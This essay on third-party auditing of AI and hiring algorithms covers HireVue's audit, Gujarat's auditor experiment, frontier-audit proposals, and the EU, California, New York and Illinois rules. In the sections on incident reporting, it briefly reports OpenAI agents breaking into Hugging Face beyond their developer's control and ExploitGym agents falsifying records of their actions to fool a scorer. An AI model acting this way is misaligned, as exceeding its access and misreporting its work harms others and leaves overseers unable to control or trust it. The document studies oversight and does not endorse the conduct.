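ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) states on its first page that its audit of HireVue was not comprehensive. The audit left out the tests HireVue designed for individual clients, and the use it examined was not necessarily typical. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on whether HireVue had made the promised improvements. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA relied on HireVue's documents and did not analyse its data or test its models directly.

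In January 2021, HireVue said in a press release that its software's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", as The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) reports. HireVue quoted ORCAA's audit accurately, but an employer who read only the press release could easily have thought that ORCAA had cleared the software in general. Brookings accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and notes that the company put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement, which made the caveats harder to find. ORCAA deserves some of the blame too, since "work as advertised" is a sweeping phrase for a review of documents and interviews.

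The audit was of some use. HireVue had been setting aside about 5 percent of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech. Analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened more often to some ethnic groups, mainly because they gave more very short answers. HireVue began scoring those answers by software, which closed the gap in how often each group was sent to a human reviewer. ORCAA did not report whether the change improved anyone's chance of a job.

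Brookings contrasts this with the audit that pymetrics funded. Those auditors examined data and source code for seven models, some chosen at random, and did not tell pymetrics in advance what they would look for. They received payment before delivering any results and kept the right to publish. Two cases can't prove that payment terms made the difference, but a company probably can't use a fee it has already paid to soften a report.

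### The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out eight principles for audits of the most advanced developers. Auditors should be independent experts who cover a wide range of risks, examine the whole company, have deep but secure access, use rigorous methods, keep auditing as systems change, state how confident they are in their conclusions and communicate clearly. Some of the paper's many authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which would probably be hired for some of these audits, so the proposals need to be checked against evidence from other sources.

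New York's experience supports a broad scope, because a single statistic left out most of what an applicant would want to know. Gujarat's experience is a reason for caution about breadth. Auditors who misreported there were easy to catch because they had reported something narrow that others could measure again. A broad audit of an AI company will include many judgements that nobody can check this way, so it would be sensible to include some narrow measurements that a second team can repeat, such as a failure rate on a fixed set of conversations.

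Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how far they can trust an audit. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for advanced AI. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among its first examples. Level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller look at the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

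HireVue's customers would have learned from a label of this kind that ORCAA had taken some things on trust, if HireVue had been required to print the label in its press release. Labels can also mislead, as when one of New York's auditors announced that tools had "passed" even though the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. Someone other than the auditor and the company would have to decide whether an audit deserved its level.

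Evidence from New York also supports the proposal that audit findings should lapse when the system changes. The law there requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as before. A new date on an audit is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested the current system. AI auditors should at least have to record which version of the model they tested and when.

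To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties, and want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods before people who leave an AI company can work as auditors, or people who leave an auditor can join an AI company. Disclosure probably isn't enough, because everyone in Gujarat already knew who paid the auditors. Cooling-off periods remove one reason for leniency, which is the hope of a job at the company being audited. They may also weaken the friendships that critics of embedded evaluators worry about. But they would not have changed the main incentive in Gujarat, where the same firms reported differently depending on who hired them.

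The best-supported reform is therefore to change how auditors are chosen and paid. Brundage and colleagues say that alternative payment models should be "urgently explored". In a version based on the Gujarat experiment, each developer would pay into a fund, and an outside body would use it to assign a qualified auditor at a fee that covered the work. Assignments might have to last several years, because an auditor needs time to learn a company's systems. A developer could object to an auditor with poor security or ties to a competitor, but should not be able to choose the replacement.

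They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator already had a similar power under the old system, but it did not prevent widespread false reporting. The trial added a high chance that someone would repeat the auditor's work. Brookings notes that the US board has made little use of its powers and that its effect on the market is uncertain. A new body for AI would need money and staff to redo part of each audit. Otherwise, it could end up like New York's agency, which had authority over reports but barely checked them.

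Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner, to show the danger of letting a company certify its own product when commercial pressure overrides safety. The comparison is a good argument against letting AI companies check themselves, but it is much less relevant to auditors whom the company hires. Enron and Wirecard, which they also cite, are closer parallels because outside accountants approved both companies' accounts. They blame such failures on auditors getting most of their revenue from a few large clients. That is a serious problem for AI, where there are only a few large developers to audit. But having many small clients doesn't solve the problem, because each audit team in Gujarat could serve up to 15 plants, all of which wanted lenient reports.

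### Whether there are enough experts

The main practical objection is that too few people can do this work. Thornton and colleagues warned of a shortage in 2023, and METR had only six people at Anthropic in October 2026. Even for New York's fairly simple calculations, Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 auditors, and three of them produced more than half of the reports. Stricter independence makes the shortage worse because many of the people who best understand advanced models have worked at the companies that build them, and a long cooling-off period would exclude those who left recently.

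Higher pay may reduce the shortage of auditors. In Gujarat, the new system paid almost twice what plants had been paying, and more auditors volunteered than it could use. But those audit firms already had qualified staff, while an AI auditor may need years of training, which higher pay would not shorten. Brundage and colleagues suggest pooling specialists from several organisations in consortia and automating parts of the work.

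Random checks also make good use of scarce experts. If checkers repeat one reading in five, chosen at random, they have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one of an auditor's ten falsified readings. If five developers each needed 40 auditors, repeating a fifth of the work would take about 40 more people, who could be the most experienced ones. Random checks work only when someone can repeat the work, so they help less with judgements about a company's safety culture or a model's hidden aims.

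Agencies sometimes fail to use the expertise they already have. According to DLA Piper, the comptroller found that New York's agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. More experts would not have fixed either failure.

Where experts really are scarce, it is better to audit fewer companies than to let each company choose a convenient auditor, because the old audits in Gujarat cost money and gave the regulator almost no information. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to companies that develop advanced models or greatly extend them. This is a reasonable way to ration experts, but it excludes most makers of companion apps.

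## What laws and agreements let auditors see

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028, and each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The other main regimes rely mostly on government inspectors, companies' own reports or promises.

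| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must accept outside assessment | Developers of models with "systemic risk" that sign a voluntary code, with two exemptions | Nobody | Nobody | Large developers, yearly from 2028 | Six companies, by their own promise |
| Who picks the assessor | The developer, or the EU's AI Office for its own tests | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The company |
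| Guaranteed access | Model internals under the code; whatever the AI Office can demand | None | None | Materials "reasonably necessary" to check compliance | Not specified |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | Safety plans and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions | As in California | As in California, plus the auditor's redacted report | Not specified |
| Incidents that companies must report | Serious incidents, including serious harm to one person's health | Four narrow kinds, within 15 days | The same four, within 72 hours | The same four, within 72 hours | None |

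### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which are roughly what researchers call foundation models. Its strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 calculations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission had to wait a year before enforcing them.

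According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the European Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models, test them and order companies to fix problems. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

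The AI Office can test a model without the developer's invitation, whereas METR needed one at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Act also lets the Office appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf, so it could use auditors whom the developer neither chose nor paid. That would remove the incentive that distorted the old audits in Gujarat.

The main obstacle is staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office has begun by asking for information, the mildest of its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes requests on 1 September to more than 30 companies, about one for each person in the unit. These requests may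 be a second batch, or the two sources may give different dates for the same letters.

Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they meet the Act's requirements, although following it is not conclusive proof that they do. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The evaluators should get adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, word probabilities, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The written terms cover much of the white-box access that Casper and colleagues wanted.

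However, the developer picks these evaluators, and can do without them if its model is demonstrably about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it makes reasonable efforts to find evaluators and fails. The second exemption could become common while so few people can do the work.

The Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to one person's health, to the AI Office without undue delay. According to the Code, information about the lead-up to an incident "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident. Signatories therefore agree to keep track of relevant information beforehand. An investigator looking into a chatbot's advice a year later would depend on such records.

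These powers help only if the AI Office knows what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The break-in came a few weeks before the enforcement powers began, so it was not a fair test of them.

### California

California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) does not require audits. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a major new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently meet this last requirement by stating that none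 did.

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interprets SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for future policy. The state trusts companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. This approach is close to what Casper and Bommasani each proposed, since the law puts few limits on what a company may build.

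SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model or send in an auditor, so the state must largely trust what companies report. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, usually every three months, summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but someone first has to discover that the statement is false or misleading. METR could judge Anthropic's public wording about the pace of its research because it had read the private estimate, but an official with only a summary probably could not have done so.

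Whistleblowers may fill part of this gap. The Act protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation, but only if their job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who reads complaints about a chatbot's advice probably isn't covered, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

Singer and colleagues also want California to go beyond SB 53 by strengthening outside evaluation and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. After finishing work on the report, one of its writers joined Anthropic, another joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser joined OpenAI. These moves illustrate why Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods, though they don't discredit the report.

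### Why nobody had to report the Hugging Face break-in

Goyal, Cen and Ho point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting, because SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents". The Act defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents took code and data from Hugging Face, and no published account mentions an injury.
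2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The Act sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the possible causes, so the break-in was the right kind of event but apparently on far too small a scale.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but they are not known to have injured anyone.
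4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. An exception applies if this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The fourth kind comes closest. It has an exception for tests designed to elicit the deception, which doesn't apply to the other kinds, although Goyal and colleagues describe the whole definition as limited to behaviour outside an evaluation. Some agents in ExploitGym falsified records of what they had done, and many intended to fool the scorer. Because ExploitGym was a test of hacking, a lawyer could argue that the exception did not cover them. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the deception was aimed at its controls and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, so one that would rather not report can easily justify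 staying silent.

Extending the definition to every serious break-in would not have led to earlier disclosure in this case. OpenAI's staff found the Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, and the company announced its responsibility the next day. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August.

A rule that covered near misses could have mattered more. OpenAI received its first security alert on 27 June, and the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. California's reporting deadline would have been 12 July, a day after those commands. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have been 30 June, leaving officials eleven days to ask why the tests were still running. Officials would also have needed to understand the alert, which OpenAI's own on-call staff misjudged.

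### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It uses California's definition of a critical safety incident and, like SB 53, requires no audits. It sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, that will mostly receive documents. Gujarat's trial also used central funding, but to pay auditors who visited the plants.

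The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has much the same rules on disclosure and incidents, but also requires audits. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The auditor's report must explain the methods and the information reviewed, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose conflicts of interest.

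Under these requirements, anyone who read the report would have seen the limits of ORCAA's work for HireVue. The requirements do less about the problem found in the Gujarat trial, because the Act doesn't stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year.

Another weakness is that the state gets the report from the developer, whereas the regulator in Gujarat got its copy from the auditor. Under the Act, the auditor delivers the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state. If officials ask to see the report, the Act entitles them to a version that can still be redacted. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, but the Act doesn't clearly give them a right to it.

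Illinois auditors will also check companies mainly against the companies' own plans, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass easily. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. They give New York City's hiring law as an example of rules too narrow to change much. The Illinois Act runs all of these risks, because its plans cover only catastrophes and a signed report of compliance could help a company defend itself after another kind of harm.

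The fines are small compared with large developers' revenue. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. In all three states, smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

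Other state laws concern the auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's SB 813 will bring together working groups to set standards for independent verifiers. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. Standards could make audits easier to compare, but none of these measures gives an auditor the right to enter a company.

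### Federal bills and the White House accord

Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. Mills reports that in September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, the fine for a five-day violation would exceed California's maximum for one violation. A federal law could also displace the state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

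For now the main federal measure is the White House accord of September 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and in December they agreed to dates. According to Stan, the companies promised that by 31 December they would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

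Companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards that the auditors might use are due. The auditors could help make the standards testable, but they would then be judging their own work later. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its pledge by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if it published nothing.

A deadline for hiring auditors does not settle what they should measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want is still "notoriously difficult", and that experts disagree about the key risks. Without agreed tests or rules on access, the six auditors may do such different work that nobody can compare their conclusions.

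### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Goyal and colleagues note that even someone who can only query a model may be able to infer some of its design or extract its training data. Stolen weights would let a criminal run the model without its safeguards. Users' conversations can contain medical details and confessions. A report that explains how to defeat a safeguard may help attackers. California's legislators gave a similar reason for exempting incident reports from the state's public records law.

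One remedy is to have auditors examine the material on the company's premises. Illinois lets companies require this and restrict auditors' notes and copies. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that outsiders need to examine models' internals and discusses how to make this secure. Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" access serves the same purpose by preventing copying of the weights.

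Secure rooms make it harder to check the auditors. In Gujarat, other people repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings. A second team can't repeat part of a model audit in this way if the first team had to leave its notes behind or wasn't allowed to take notes at all. A company could instead keep the auditor's working files sealed on its own premises and open them only for a checker it did not choose. The Illinois Act requires companies to keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but it doesn't require them to keep the working files.

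A second remedy is a confidential annex. The auditor publishes the conclusions and puts the sensitive evidence in an annex for a regulator or a cleared expert. In the Hugging Face investigation, an annex would have let that reader see the excerpts that OpenAI kept out of the public report and judge whether the paraphrases were fair. The three state laws require companies to describe and justify each redaction in documents they publish, as far as they can without revealing the protected information.

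Companies can also report only to regulators. Signatories of the EU's Code send the AI Office their full safety frameworks within five business days of confirming them, and the Act binds the office to confidentiality. This protects secrets well, but the public has to trust the regulator's competence. In California, the public will get an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. A summary showing no incidents will be poor evidence of a safe year, because the break-in at Hugging Face may not count as an incident.

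These interests call for different treatment. A trade secret about a model often loses its value when competitors catch up, so publishing it after a year or two might do the company little damage. Details of an attack also become less dangerous once developers have fixed the flaw. Yet none of the three state laws sets a date when a redaction expires. Users' privacy needs protection for longer, but users can agree to let an auditor read their conversations, so a company that cites their privacy should at least have to ask them.

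### Where an injured user would appear

The hypothetical chatbot from the earlier examples causes six injuries a month, and its developer would probably not have to report any of them under the state laws. The 72 injuries in a year exceed the threshold of 50, but they do not come from a single incident, and bad advice to a distressed person is not on the list of catastrophic causes. Legislators also do not seem to have meant bad advice when they referred to losing control of a model. If the chatbot is a companion app built on another company's model, its maker has probably not trained a frontier model and so has no duties under these laws.

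An Illinois auditor might come across complaints about such injuries while examining how the company handles incidents. But the audit concerns compliance with rules on catastrophic risk, so the auditor would not have to follow up or report them. Under the White House accord, the auditor's access and duties depend entirely on its contract with the company.

The EU's rules are the most likely to bring one of these injuries to an official's attention, because serious harm to one person's health is enough to trigger them. But this depends on the model's developer learning of the injury, and the relevant chapter of the Code covers models, not the products built on them. If an app maker holds the conversations and a hospital holds the medical record, the developer may not know about the injury. 高 describes an online tool through which anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected violation,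 so a family could alert the office directly. The office could then demand the developer's records, though the public might never see them.

Legislators could require companies to file a report whenever they learn that a user came to serious harm soon after a dangerous reply. For the invented chatbot, this would produce at most 24 reports a month, and 18 of those people would have come to harm anyway. The reports would be weak evidence that the chatbot caused the harm, but an investigator could use them to identify which 24 of the month's 100,000 conversations to read first.
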